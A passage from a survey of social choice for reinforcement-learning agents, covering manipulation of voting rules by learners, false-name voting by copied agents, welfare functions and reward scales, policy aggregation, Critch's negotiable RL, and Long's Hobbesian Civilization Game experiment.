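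Borda was highly manipulable, and even small networks learned to manipulate it. Holliday and colleagues quote Borda's remark that his method was "intended for only honest men". The most resistant rules overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which resolves a cycle of majorities by discarding its weakest link. A network that knew only who would win under honest voting gained almost nothing by manipulating these two rules, and sometimes ended up worse off. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, a network with the same information achieved 30 to 40% of the gain available to an ideal manipulator with full knowledge.

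No rule was immune in every setting. With the head-to-head results as input, sufficiently large networks learned to gain by manipulating all eight rules in two of the three models that generated voters' preferences. One of these rules was Nanson's, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Finding a successful manipulation of Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but this worst-case result offered little protection with six candidates. In the third model, where voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, the networks could not gain by manipulating Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens if every voter manipulates, and whether the group gains or loses as a result.

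Work on iterative voting, in which the same voters repeat an election and can change their ballots after seeing each result, is relevant to both questions. In the five agents' plurality vote, full contribution wins with two votes because the other three agents each back a different option. If agent 4 switches from a quarter to half, half ties with full. If agent 5 then also switches to half, half wins by 3 to 2, and half beats every other option head to head. Agents 4 and 5 did not vote for their favourites, but the group got a better result. Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues likewise argue in *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* that a restricted form of manipulation can be beneficial in repeated elections.

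Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), in *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, tested whether reinforcement learners would find such improvements. Each agent had private preferences over the candidates, voted in repeated plurality elections, and received a reward that depended on the winner. The agents all changed their votes at the same time, and the previous winner was their only information about the others. Grandi (2024), in *Can AI and Democracy Be Reconciled?*, reports results for nine voters and seven candidates, measured by Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which that candidate wins. After 50 to 100 rounds, the learners' plurality vote did as well on this measure as a single-round Borda count. Grandi also describes an experiment with 147 people in which repetition significantly raised welfare in four of five elections.

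In *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, a thesis from the same research group, Liekah moved the learners to referendums with several yes-or-no questions. The thesis begins with a case in which honest voting produces everyone's last choice. Three voters face three proposals. Each voter wants a different pair to pass and the third to fail, and least wants all three to pass. Every proposal has two supporters, so a majority vote on each question passes all three.

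Liekah's simulations had 3 to 15 agents and 3 to 6 questions. Each agent used a bandit algorithm, which kept a running estimate of the reward from each possible ballot. Some agents usually chose the ballot with the highest estimate and picked at random 10% of the time, while others favoured ballots they had rarely tried. Each game lasted 2,000 rounds, and Liekah averaged 500 games for each setting. The quality score was the result's average Borda score under the agents' own rankings.

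Scores rose when the reward was the Borda score itself, although larger groups needed more rounds. In a second version, the reward halved with each step down the agent's ranking. Three agents with three questions still learned well, but with 15 agents or six questions, scores improved little or not at all. The halving probably explains this. Six questions have 64 possible results, and under the second reward an agent's tenth choice earns almost the same as its last. Agents that always cast the ballot that looked best and never explored got stuck on mediocre results.

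In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) made every voter a deep reinforcement learner, in elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. The voters elected a committee by approval ballots, under three rules designed to represent different groups of voters. When the agents knew each other's preferences and a false ballot could benefit the voter casting it, they reliably learned to cast one, often by withholding approval from their favourite candidate. This works because the rules give a ballot less weight once some of the candidates it approves have won. If the favourite would win anyway, leaving it off gives the ballot more weight in electing someone else.

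When the agents knew only their own preferences, they stopped doing this and simply approved their top few candidates. These ballots were honest in that no agent skipped a candidate it preferred to one it approved. They were also stable, in that no agent could gain more than 0.05 by changing its strategy, on a scale where each voter's utilities sum to 1. But the agents typically approved fewer candidates than would have been best for the group. Bürgermeister and colleagues then compared 576 elections in a simplified game where each voter only chose how many candidates to approve. Requiring each voter to approve at least 40% as many candidates as there were seats raised welfare in about half of these elections and lowered it in 3%.

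Learning raised the quality of the winner in repeated plurality votes but left results below the optimum in committee elections. The first finding compares learners with honest plurality voting, which often misses the Condorcet winner and so leaves plenty of room for improvement. Bürgermeister and colleagues instead compared their learners with the best result that any number of approvals could produce. Neither finding supports a general claim that learners corrupt elections.

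These experiments also cover only voting. An agent's reward depends on who wins, and it makes no decisions after the vote, so it cannot vote for restraint and then overfish. The results therefore apply to the stage at which a group chooses a binding law or a leader from several candidates, and cannot show whether agents will cooperate afterwards. They suggest avoiding the Borda count when the voters are learners, and perhaps letting a group vote several times before the result takes effect.

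### Agents that can vote more than once

The voting rules described so far take the number of voters as given. But an operator can easily start a second instance of a software agent, and if each instance has its own account, there is no simple way to tell a copy from an independent voter. Computer scientists call posing as several participants a Sybil attack, or false-name manipulation when the aim is to influence a vote or an auction.

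In the example where three agents gain 0.5 and two lose 3, a majority vote passes the rule by 3 to 2. If agent 4 adds two copies of itself, the rule fails by 4 to 3. The group is better off without the rule, but its supporters can add copies too, and then the side with more computing power wins, regardless of how much the agents gain or lose.

Payments don't solve the problem. Under the VCG mechanism, agent 1 had to pay 5 to force this rule through alone. Suppose it creates one copy, and each of the two identities claims a gain of 10. The reported total is now 15. It would still be 5 if either identity were removed, so neither changes the result on its own and neither pays. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a similar trick in an auction of two items. A bidder who values the pair at $80 faces a rival who bids $100 for it. The bidder uses two names, bids $80 for one item under each, and wins both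 for a total of $40.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if an agent can never do better by voting more than once. For two options, Conitzer and Yokoo present a rule with this property. If all votes go to the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. An agent that prefers A faces one of three situations:

- The others have cast no votes for B. A single vote for A then makes A win.
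- The others have voted for both options. The coin decides whatever the agent does.
- The others have all voted for B. One vote for A forces a coin toss, and further votes add nothing.

One honest vote is enough in all three cases, but the rule hardly responds to the votes. If 100 agents prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time.

Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that no rule can do better if it must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and ensure that no voter gains by abstaining or casting extra votes. The proof includes rules that use chance. With two options, every such rule picks one at random with some fixed probability and otherwise applies the unanimity rule above. With more options, it picks one at random with some fixed probability and otherwise draws two at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. Offering fewer options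 or assuming single-peaked preferences does not help, because the result is already this bad for two options.

This is a serious loss for a group of learners. Suppose all agents prefer full contribution, but each votes against it 10% of the time because it is exploring or has not finished learning. In a group of five, the vote is unanimously in favour 59% of the time. A coin toss decides the other cases, so full contribution wins about 80% of the time overall. In a group of 25, it wins only 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from a coin toss alone. Majority rule would adopt full contribution 99% of the time in the group of five and almost always in the group of 25.

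Wagman and Conitzer showed how to regain some responsiveness if each extra vote has a cost, c, measured against a gain of 1 from winning. When both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote therefore raises an agent's chance of winning by at most c, so the expected gain never exceeds the vote's cost. With c at 0.15, a 3–2 lead wins 65% of the time and a 5–2 lead 95%. As the electorate grows, close results become rare, and the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1.

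Two features of software agents weaken this result. First, a new account may cost very little compared with the value of winning. If a favourable law is worth a thousand times as much as a new account, c is 0.001, and even a lead of 100 votes gives only a 60% chance of winning. Second, agents can share the cost of extra votes. With c at 0.15 and the vote tied at 2–2, two allies who each buy one more vote raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.3 for a cost of 0.15. Copies of one model, or agents of one company, could form such coalitions especially easily. Wagman and Conitzer derived the best rule that withstands these coalitions. With c at 0.1 and each voter supporting the leading option with a probability of up to two thirds, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

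### Verified identities and one vote per principal

These theorems apply only where nobody can verify who is casting each ballot. If an election authority can verify identities, each voter gets one ballot and majority rule works as before. In most simulations, the experimenter fixes the list of voters, so the problem never arises.

Verification is harder on an open network. Conitzer and Yokoo review several methods that designers have tried with human users, some of which make little sense for software. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and difficult for computers, would shut out legitimate software voters along with the copies. Limits on accounts per internet address are unreliable because many users can share an address, as agents in one data centre might. A third approach is to check how users are connected, because an attacker can link its false identities to each other but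 has trouble getting genuine users to link to them.

Complete verification may also be unnecessary. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) proposes that the authority running the vote look at the ballots first, then check whether certain groups of them came from different agents. If they did not, the authority discards some of them. The aim is to check just enough that agents gain nothing by using extra identities. Majority voting is one of Conitzer's examples. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, by Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, covers elections in which the designer can limit false identities but cannot eliminate them. The designer then wants a high probability of the correct outcome and a statistical method for evaluating the result.

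Another solution is to attach the vote to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) sketches a society in which every citizen has one "voting avatar", an agent that a central authority authenticates to vote for that citizen. A principal could then run a thousand copies of its agent and still have only one vote, so ordinary voting rules work again, though they keep all their usual weaknesses.

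Giving each principal one vote stops them from gaining votes by copying agents, but a firm could still register subsidiaries to get more votes, though that costs more than copying a program. It also ignores how much each principal has at stake. In a fishery with 100 boats, a company that runs 90 of them would have one vote, while the ten people who own one boat each would have ten votes in total. Those owners could vote for a law that closes the fishery to fleets. If each boat had a vote instead, the company could exempt its own boats from every limit. Neither way of assigning votes is obviously right, and no voting rule can settle the choice, because a rule can't be applied until someone has decided who the voters are.

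### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

That list also leaves some of those affected without a vote. Suppose the five agents' public good is a dam, and each unit they contribute takes water worth 1.5 from villages downstream. If everyone contributes, the five agents gain 5 in total and the villages lose 7.5. All five vote in favour, so any rule that meets Arrow's unanimity condition must approve the dam. Without a binding vote, each agent would have kept its unit and the villages their water. Similarly, sellers who compete on price each gain by undercutting the others, and a binding vote on a common price would stop the undercutting at their customers' expense.

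Agents can cooperate in this way without a formal vote. Sellers who compete in the same market for a long time can keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to match a price cut.

Extending the vote to outsiders helps only if there are enough of them. If 25 villagers lose 0.3 each, they defeat the dam by 25 to 5. If three villagers lose 2.5 each, the total harm is the same but the dam passes by 5 to 3. A group that may vote to exile its members can also turn a minority into outsiders.

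Charging the group for the damage works regardless of the number of victims. If the five agents share a charge of 1.5 for each unit contributed, full contribution leaves each of them with 0.5 instead of 2. Each gets 1 by keeping the unit, so they vote against the dam. If the damage were only 0.5 per unit, each would get 1.5 from full contribution, so they would build the dam, and the total gain would exceed the harm. But the five agents would never vote for such a charge, so someone outside the group has to impose it.

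## Combining the agents' interests into one welfare score or one policy

A yes-or-no vote can leave a group worse off because it doesn't measure how much each agent gains or loses. A welfare function combines these amounts into a score for every joint policy, which is a plan for what each agent does in every situation. The group adopts the policy with the highest score.

### Three welfare functions

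Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives formulas for several welfare functions, including the following three. Agent i's payoff is uᵢ.

- Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- Egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off agent, min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).
- Nash welfare is the product, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. In bargaining problems, each uᵢ is a gain over the disagreement point, the payoff the agent gets if the group reaches no agreement.

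The sum of the agents' payoffs doesn't depend on how they are divided. Endriss points out that it ranks payoffs of 101 and 0 above 50 and 50. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's payoff. The product rises with both the total and the equality of the payoffs, so it ranks 4 and 4 (product 16) above 2 and 6 (product 12), although both pairs sum to 8.

In the five-agent public goods game, full contribution is the only combination of choices that maximises any of the three functions, with a sum of 10, a lowest payoff of 2 and a product of 32. The functions have different maxima when different joint policies favour different agents. The following example has two agents, each with a disagreement point of 0.

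| Joint policy | Payoffs | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6 and 4 | 10 | 4 | **24** |
| C | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 | **4.5** | 20.25 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, the Nash rule picks B, and the egalitarian rule picks C. Agent 2's payoffs would be 10 times larger if its designer counted single fish instead of crates of ten.

| Joint policy | Payoffs | Sum | Lowest | Product |
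|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 10 | 20 | **10** | 100 |
| B | 6 and 40 | 46 | 6 | **240** |
| C | 4.5 and 45 | **49.5** | 4.5 | 202.5 |

The utilitarian choice moves from A to C, because agent 2's payoffs now dominate the sum. The egalitarian choice moves from C to A, because agent 1 now appears worse off than agent 2 under both B and C. The Nash choice is still B, because every product has grown by the same factor.

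### Rewards on arbitrary scales

This change of units does not change how a reinforcement learner behaves. If a Q-learner's table starts at zero, multiplying all its rewards by ten multiplies every entry by ten, so the same action still has the highest entry. An observer could not tell from the agent's behavior which scale its designer had used, yet the utilitarian and egalitarian choices depend on that scale.

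*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) makes the same point about games in general. Changing one player's units doesn't change a game's equilibria, but it can change which outcome has the highest total. In the paper's two-player example, the best total is 1.5 times the total at equilibrium. Tripling one player's payoffs raises this ratio to 1.625, while the corresponding ratio of Nash products stays at 2.25. An experiment that measures cooperation by the agents' total reward has the same weakness unless all the rewards share a unit.

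Economists have long disagreed about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and John Harsanyi argued the opposite in 1955, in defence of adding utilities up. For artificial agents, whether rewards can be compared depends on where they come from. Payoffs in the public goods game are all shares of the same pot or units that agents kept out of it, so adding them makes sense. But if several companies each write a reward function for their own agent, the rewards have no common unit.

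Shilov and colleagues note that when neither units nor zero points are comparable, a few standard conditions leave only the Nash product of gains over a baseline, possibly with different weights for different agents. The agents must then agree on the baseline. If agent 1 in the first table could earn 5 without an agreement, it would gain 5 under A and 1 under B, and it would reject C. The products would be 5 × 1 = 5 for A and 1 × 4 = 4 for B, so the Nash choice would change to A. Agent 1 therefore benefits from having a good fallback, or from convincing the others that it has one. The utilitarian ranking would stay the same, because subtracting 5 from all of agent 1's payoffs lowers every sum equally.

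Another solution is to rescale each agent's payoffs so that its worst possible outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, then add them. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that this stops agents from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. If each agent's worst possible payoff is 0, the rescaled sums in the example are 1.22 for A, 1.49 for B and 1.45 for C, so B wins whatever units agent 2 uses. However, the result now depends on which options are available, and adding a losing option can change the winner. Suppose a fourth policy gives agent 1 a payoff of 0 and agent 2 a payoff of 20. Agent 2's rescaled payoffs from the other policies shrink to between 0.05 and 0.23, and A wins with 1.05, ahead of the new policy with 1.00 and B with 0.80.

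The Nash product also has an advantage concerning subgroups. Suppose each of the two agents controls half the probability in a lottery over policies. Agent 2 could put its half on C and expect at least 2.25, more than it gets from A. Agent 1 could put its half on A and expect at least 5, more than it gets from C. Only B gives both agents at least what their own half would secure. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested this property, called the ex-ante core, on a small model of people writing a joint statement word by word. The Nash policy always had the property, but the utilitarian policy became easy for subgroups to block as opinions grew more polarised.

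*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends Nash welfare partly because designers don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards. But they have to apply the formula to long-run payoffs. If two boats take turns fishing and each catch is worth 2, the product of their payoffs is 0 in every round, because one of them earns nothing that round. Each boat's average payoff is 1, so the product of the averages is 1.

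### Policy aggregation

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing payoffs between agents by using voting rules, which need only each agent's ranking of the options. Here the options are policies, and there are too many to rank. With 243 states and 6 actions, there are 6²⁴³ ways to assign one action to every state, and infinitely many policies that mix actions at random.

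The method starts with a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agents share the states, actions and probabilities, but each agent i has its own reward, Rᵢ(s, a), for taking action a in state s.

1. It describes each policy by its occupancies. The occupancy d(s, a) is the share of time, in the long run, that the system spends in state s taking action a. Dividing d(s, a) by the total time in state s recovers the policy.
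2. Agent i's average reward is the sum of d(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions.
3. Occupancies cannot be negative, they must add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These constraints are linear, so the possible occupancies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each point in this state-action occupancy polytope stands for a policy.
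4. All the policies that an agent likes less than a given policy lie on one side of a straight cut through the polytope. The volume on that side, as a share of the whole, is the policy's rank for that agent. A rank of 0.8 means that the agent prefers the policy to 80% of all policies.

Doubling an agent's rewards, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its ranks. Alamdari and colleagues use these ranks to adapt several rules from social choice theory:

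- Under approval voting, an agent approves every policy with a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With α at 1, each agent approves only its best policies, which is plurality voting.
- The Borda count adds up the agents' ranks for each policy.
- The proportional veto core lets any x% of the agents veto x% of the policies. A group with x% of the agents can block a policy if all its members prefer more than (100 − x)% of all policies to it.
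- Quantile fairness looks at the lowest rank that any agent gives a policy. The max-quantile rule makes this lowest rank as high as possible.

A small fishery shows how much these rules can differ. Three agents each fish their own ground, and one ground has to close each week. There is one state and three actions, so the polytope is a triangle. If a policy closes an agent's ground for a fraction x of the weeks, that agent prefers it to a fraction (1 − x)² of all policies.

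| Rule | Closures |
|---|---|
| Plurality | One ground closes every week, the others never |
| Approval with α = 0.8 | One ground closes in at least 79% of weeks |
| Borda count | One ground closes every week, the others never |
| Proportional veto core | No ground closes in more than about 42% of weeks |
| Max-quantile | Each ground closes in a third of weeks |

Always closing the same ground wins under plurality because it is the best policy for two of the three agents. It also has the highest Borda score, since its ranks of 1, 1 and 0 add up to 2, while equal closures have a rank of 4/9 for each agent, which adds up to 1.33. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, some policy has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every agent. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass achieves this.

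Using volumes makes the result independent of reward scales but dependent on how the designer lists the actions. If the fishery's software has two identical commands for closing ground 1, policies drawn at random close it more often, so agent 1 ranks any given number of closures higher. The max-quantile rule then closes ground 1 in about 53% of weeks instead of 33%, although nothing about the fishery has changed.

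### Complexity and experiments

Plurality voting is harder here than in an ordinary election because the rule has to find the largest group of agents that one policy can fully satisfy, and the agents' best policies may be compatible in some states and conflict in others. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding this group is NP-hard, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation unless P = NP. Approval voting is also NP-hard when α is above 7/8. When α is at most 1/e, some policy satisfies every agent, and it is easy to find if the volumes are known. Policies in the veto core and max-quantile policies can be computed efficiently, up to a small error. The complexity of the Borda count is still unknown, but a policy that every agent ranks at q or higher has at least q times the best possible Borda score.

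These hardness results concern the worst case. In the experiments, a standard solver computed each rule in under ten minutes. The task was to monitor five warehouses, each of which could be normal, at risk or having an incident. Inspecting a warehouse reset it to normal, but the system could inspect only one at a time. Each agent cared about certain warehouses, and the scale of its penalties for incidents was random. Alamdari and colleagues then rescaled every agent's result to between 0 and 1 and calculated the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents do equally well.

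| Rule | Gini, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Gini, 10 agents with random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 |

The utilitarian rule almost ignored one agent, and plurality ignored nearly all of them. But the utilitarian and egalitarian rules were likely to do badly in this setup, because agents' payoffs were put on random scales and the results were then compared on a common scale. The comparison left out the two obvious remedies, which are maximising the Nash product and maximising the sum of rescaled payoffs. The Borda count's good result may also be partly due to how Alamdari and colleagues computed it. Their fast method applies only where every agent's payoff is above a certain level,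 which rules out policies that sacrifice one agent completely, like the one the Borda count chooses in the fishery.

### From one system to many agents

Alamdari and colleagues designed policy aggregation to align one AI system with many people. Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models on human feedback, usually without deliberately choosing an aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that common training objectives amount to a Borda count. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that the standard method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because its ranking of two responses depends on the other comparisons in the data.

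To use policy aggregation for agents that each take their own actions, a designer would have to treat every combination of actions as a single action. With two actions each, five agents have 32 combinations and 25 agents have more than 33 million. Alamdari and colleagues say that their approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of agents, states and actions. It also requires a known environment, whereas reinforcement learners usually have to discover theirs.

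The agents would also need a way to coordinate. If two boats should take turns but each tosses its own coin to decide whether to fish, both fish in a quarter of rounds and both stay in port in another quarter. A shared coin toss or a clock would solve this. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) shows that the occupancies agents can reach by acting independently do not generally form a convex set, so a mixture of two reachable occupancies may be unreachable. The polytope therefore includes joint policies that agents cannot carry out without a shared signal.

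Agents may also misreport their rewards, and Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to policy aggregation. They expect manipulation to be difficult in practice if the system infers each agent's rewards from its behaviour, since the agent would have to act in ways that mislead the system in its favour. This protection seems weaker for software agents, because an operator could train one to behave misleadingly while the system observes it.

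### Agents with different beliefs

So far, the agents have disagreed only about what they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who also disagree about what will happen, and asks what policy they should give a machine they own together. He looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one player without being worse for the other. Each player judges the policies by its own beliefs.

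In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the color, to an even split that gives each of them 20.

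No fixed weighting of the two players' interests produces this policy. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. With a higher weight she always gets all of it, and with a lower weight Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one particular player, which still doesn't allow for the bet. The weights have to change with what the robot sees. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, at every step, it maximises a weighted sum of the players' expected utilities in which

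player j's weight = its starting weight × the probability that player j's beliefs gave to the observations so far

Each expected utility also uses that player's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake.

To prove this, Critch lets the machine choose between policies at random before it starts. The pairs of expected utilities that the players can reach then form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities. This sum equals the expected utility of one imaginary player who thinks a hidden coin has decided whether Alice's beliefs and goals are the right ones or Bob's. Each observation changes the odds on the coin by Bayes' rule, so the weights change too. If Alice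 and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem.

Small differences in predictive accuracy add up to large differences in weight. If one agent's beliefs give each observation a probability of 0.6 and the other's give it 0.5, weights that start equal reach a ratio of about 38 to 1 after 20 observations. The combined policy then favors the better predictor in nearly every conflict, including conflicts unrelated to the predictions.

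The players may agree to such a policy because their beliefs are wrong. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, the bet is worth 15 to each on average, less than the 20 from splitting the cake. The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch also notes that giving one player everything can be Pareto optimal, so the players still have to bargain over the starting weights, taking into account what each could get without a deal. Critch adds that they may lie about their beliefs, goals or fallback.

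### Giving agents a reason to follow the policy

Selecting a joint policy does not change what any agent gains by departing from it. In the public goods game, all three welfare functions select full contribution, but an agent still gains by free-riding. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) states that agents "are not obliged to play actions recommended by the principal".

Policy aggregation and Critch's theorem avoid this difficulty because one machine takes all the actions, but the people who share the machine could still try to take back control. Once the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing from the deal and has an incentive to break it. Critch and Russell (2017) warn in *Servant of Many Masters* that the approach works only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

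When agents act for themselves, a designer can limit the choice to equilibria, which are joint policies that no agent gains by leaving on its own. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) looks for the equilibrium with the highest weighted sum of payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, both players hunt stag in that equilibrium, and their payoffs total 8 instead of 4. The approach doesn't help in a single round of the public goods game, because the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Repeated games have many more equilibria to choose from using a welfare function.

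The alternative is to change the payoffs, through enforcement or payments, until the best joint policy becomes an equilibrium. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) works out when payments can do this without outside money and without leaving any agent worse off than it would be alone. The second condition limits which welfare functions a group can use. In the two-agent example, an agent that could earn 5 alone would refuse policy C, the egalitarian choice, unless the other agent paid it at least 0.5. Even agents that all want to maximise welfare can fail to coordinate if they use different welfare functions, since one would follow policy A, another B and a third C.

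## Simulations in which reinforcement learners vote

In theory, a binding vote produces cooperation because it removes the option of free-riding. A Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), was an early direct test of whether reinforcement learners discover this from their rewards. It gave Q-learners the remedy that the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes prescribed for people, which was to escape a war of all against all by handing their freedom of action to a Sovereign.

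### The Civilization Game

Four agents start in the corners of a 4×4 grid and take turns to move one square up, down, left or right. An agent owns the squares it has crossed until another agent steps onto them, which counts as an invasion. On each of its turns, an agent receives

reward = number of squares it owns + 10 if it invades − 25 if another agent has invaded it since its last turn

An agent that moves only within its own territory earns reward only from the first term, which Long calls farming. If all four agents do this, they earn a combined total of at most 16 points per round of four turns. An invasion gives the invader 10 points and takes 25 from the victim, so the group loses 15. One invasion per round cancels nearly all the income from farming, and two invasions of different victims leave the group at −14. The invader still gains, because the 25 points are deducted from another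 agent's reward.

With plain Q-learning, the four agents' combined score in this game was hardly better than that of agents that always moved at random, and their improvements did not last. The learning rate was 0.5, the discount factor was 0.99, and 10% of moves were random. Long attributes the poor results to non-stationarity.

The size of the game may matter just as much. By Long's count it has 67 million states, and the main experiments lasted 250,000 steps, so an agent could encounter less than 0.4% of them. The count looks too low, because each of the 12 squares without an agent can have any of four owners, which gives 4¹², or almost 17 million, combinations for each arrangement of the agents. A Q-learner with a table can't apply what it learned in one state to another, even if the two differ by only one square. The agents may therefore have scored badly because they had too little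 experience, rather than because they had learned to exploit each other.

### A vote to defer to the Sovereign

Long changed three things at once:

1. Whenever one agent updates its table, the other three make the same update, as if each had been in that agent's position. Every agent therefore learns from four times as many turns.
2. After every four turns, the agents vote. An agent votes yes by choosing a new action called "defer". If at least three of the four defer, all four must stay where they are until the next vote and collect their income from farming. Otherwise they move freely.
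3. The Sovereign, which is part of the environment and not a separate agent, pays every agent a bonus when a vote passes, including those that voted no. When a vote fails, the agents that voted yes lose 10 points. The thesis gives the bonus as 10 points in its description of the method and as 15 in its results.

Without the Sovereign, an agent would risk nothing by voting yes, because a failed vote would leave it where it was. The penalty makes a yes vote risky. With a bonus of 15, an agent faces the following choice.

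| Yes votes among the other three | Voting yes | Voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −10, and free movement continues | Free movement continues |
| 2 | +15, and nobody can invade | Free movement continues |
| 3 | +15, and nobody can invade | +15, and nobody can invade |

Voting yes is now worthwhile only if the agent expects at least two others to do the same, so the vote itself resembles a Stag Hunt. Long added the penalty to reflect Hobbes's view that people who lay down their arms while others keep fighting suffer for it.

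Long's learning rule helps the agents overcome this obstacle. When a vote passes, every agent updates its estimate for deferring, even if it voted no, so a successful vote no longer teaches dissenters to vote no. But the rule also partly builds in the result, because agents that voted no still credit their reward to deferring.

A successful vote also tends to be followed by another. Nobody moves after it, so the next vote takes place on the same board, where all four agents have just learned that deferring is rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single success moves their estimates halfway towards the value from the new experience. The first success can happen by chance. If each agent chose at random between four directions and deferring, at least three would defer in about one vote in 37.

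### What the experiment compared

Long ran the game three times with each kind of agent. The agents with all three changes quickly reached a high score and kept it. Their invasions fell to zero, and they passed more and more votes. The plain Q-learners improved slowly, reached a positive total only a few times, and kept switching between deferring and moving.

The high score, the absence of invasions and the successful votes all mainly measure how often the agents voted to defer, so they are not three separate signs of cooperation. Once a vote passes, no agent can move, so none can invade or receive the penalty for being invaded.

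Long never tested the vote apart from the other two changes. Both groups in this comparison could vote to defer and were bound by a majority, but they learned differently. The plain Q-learners even received the Sovereign's bonus, but their tables did not register it. If anything, the comparison suggests that a binding vote was not enough for ordinary Q-learners, which could be because a single ballot so rarely changes the result. Long's first run of plain Q-learners, which the thesis presents before the vote, does not isolate the vote's effect either, because it used a constant rate of random moves, while the later runs started at 90% and reduced the rate to under 1% by step 50,000.

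The bonus alone could explain much of the result. An agent that owns four squares earns 4 points per turn from farming, and an invasion brings 10. The 15-point bonus is larger than either and comes from outside the game, so agents might have stopped invading to get it even without a vote.

Long also had the trained agents play each other in pairs to find out what kind of dilemma the game contains. One run gave the following payoffs per step.

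| Agent | Against an agent with all three changes | Against a plain Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| With all three changes | 0.459 | 0.426 |
| Plain Q-learner | 0.446 | 0.455 |

The best reply to a cooperative partner is to cooperate, and the best reply to a plain Q-learner is to play like one, so the game is a Stag Hunt. About two thirds of 15 runs had this form. In the others, an agent could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. The two cooperative agents earned only 0.004 (less than 1%) more than the two plain Q-learners, and Long notes that payoffs vary between runs because the agents sometimes act at random, so it is unclear how much the trained agents gained from cooperating in these pairs. Where the game is a Stag Hunt, an advisory vote might have been enough, since the agents need reassurance more than enforcement, but the thesis does not test this.

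Long proposes studying the three changes separately and weakening the Sovereign until cooperation breaks down.

### A "voting mechanism" without ballots

Tcaci and Huyck, in *Navigating the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, report that the voting mechanism is crucial to whether agents cooperate. By a vote, they mean an agent's decision to cooperate or defect. Nobody combines these decisions into a collective choice, so the experiment does not test a voting rule.

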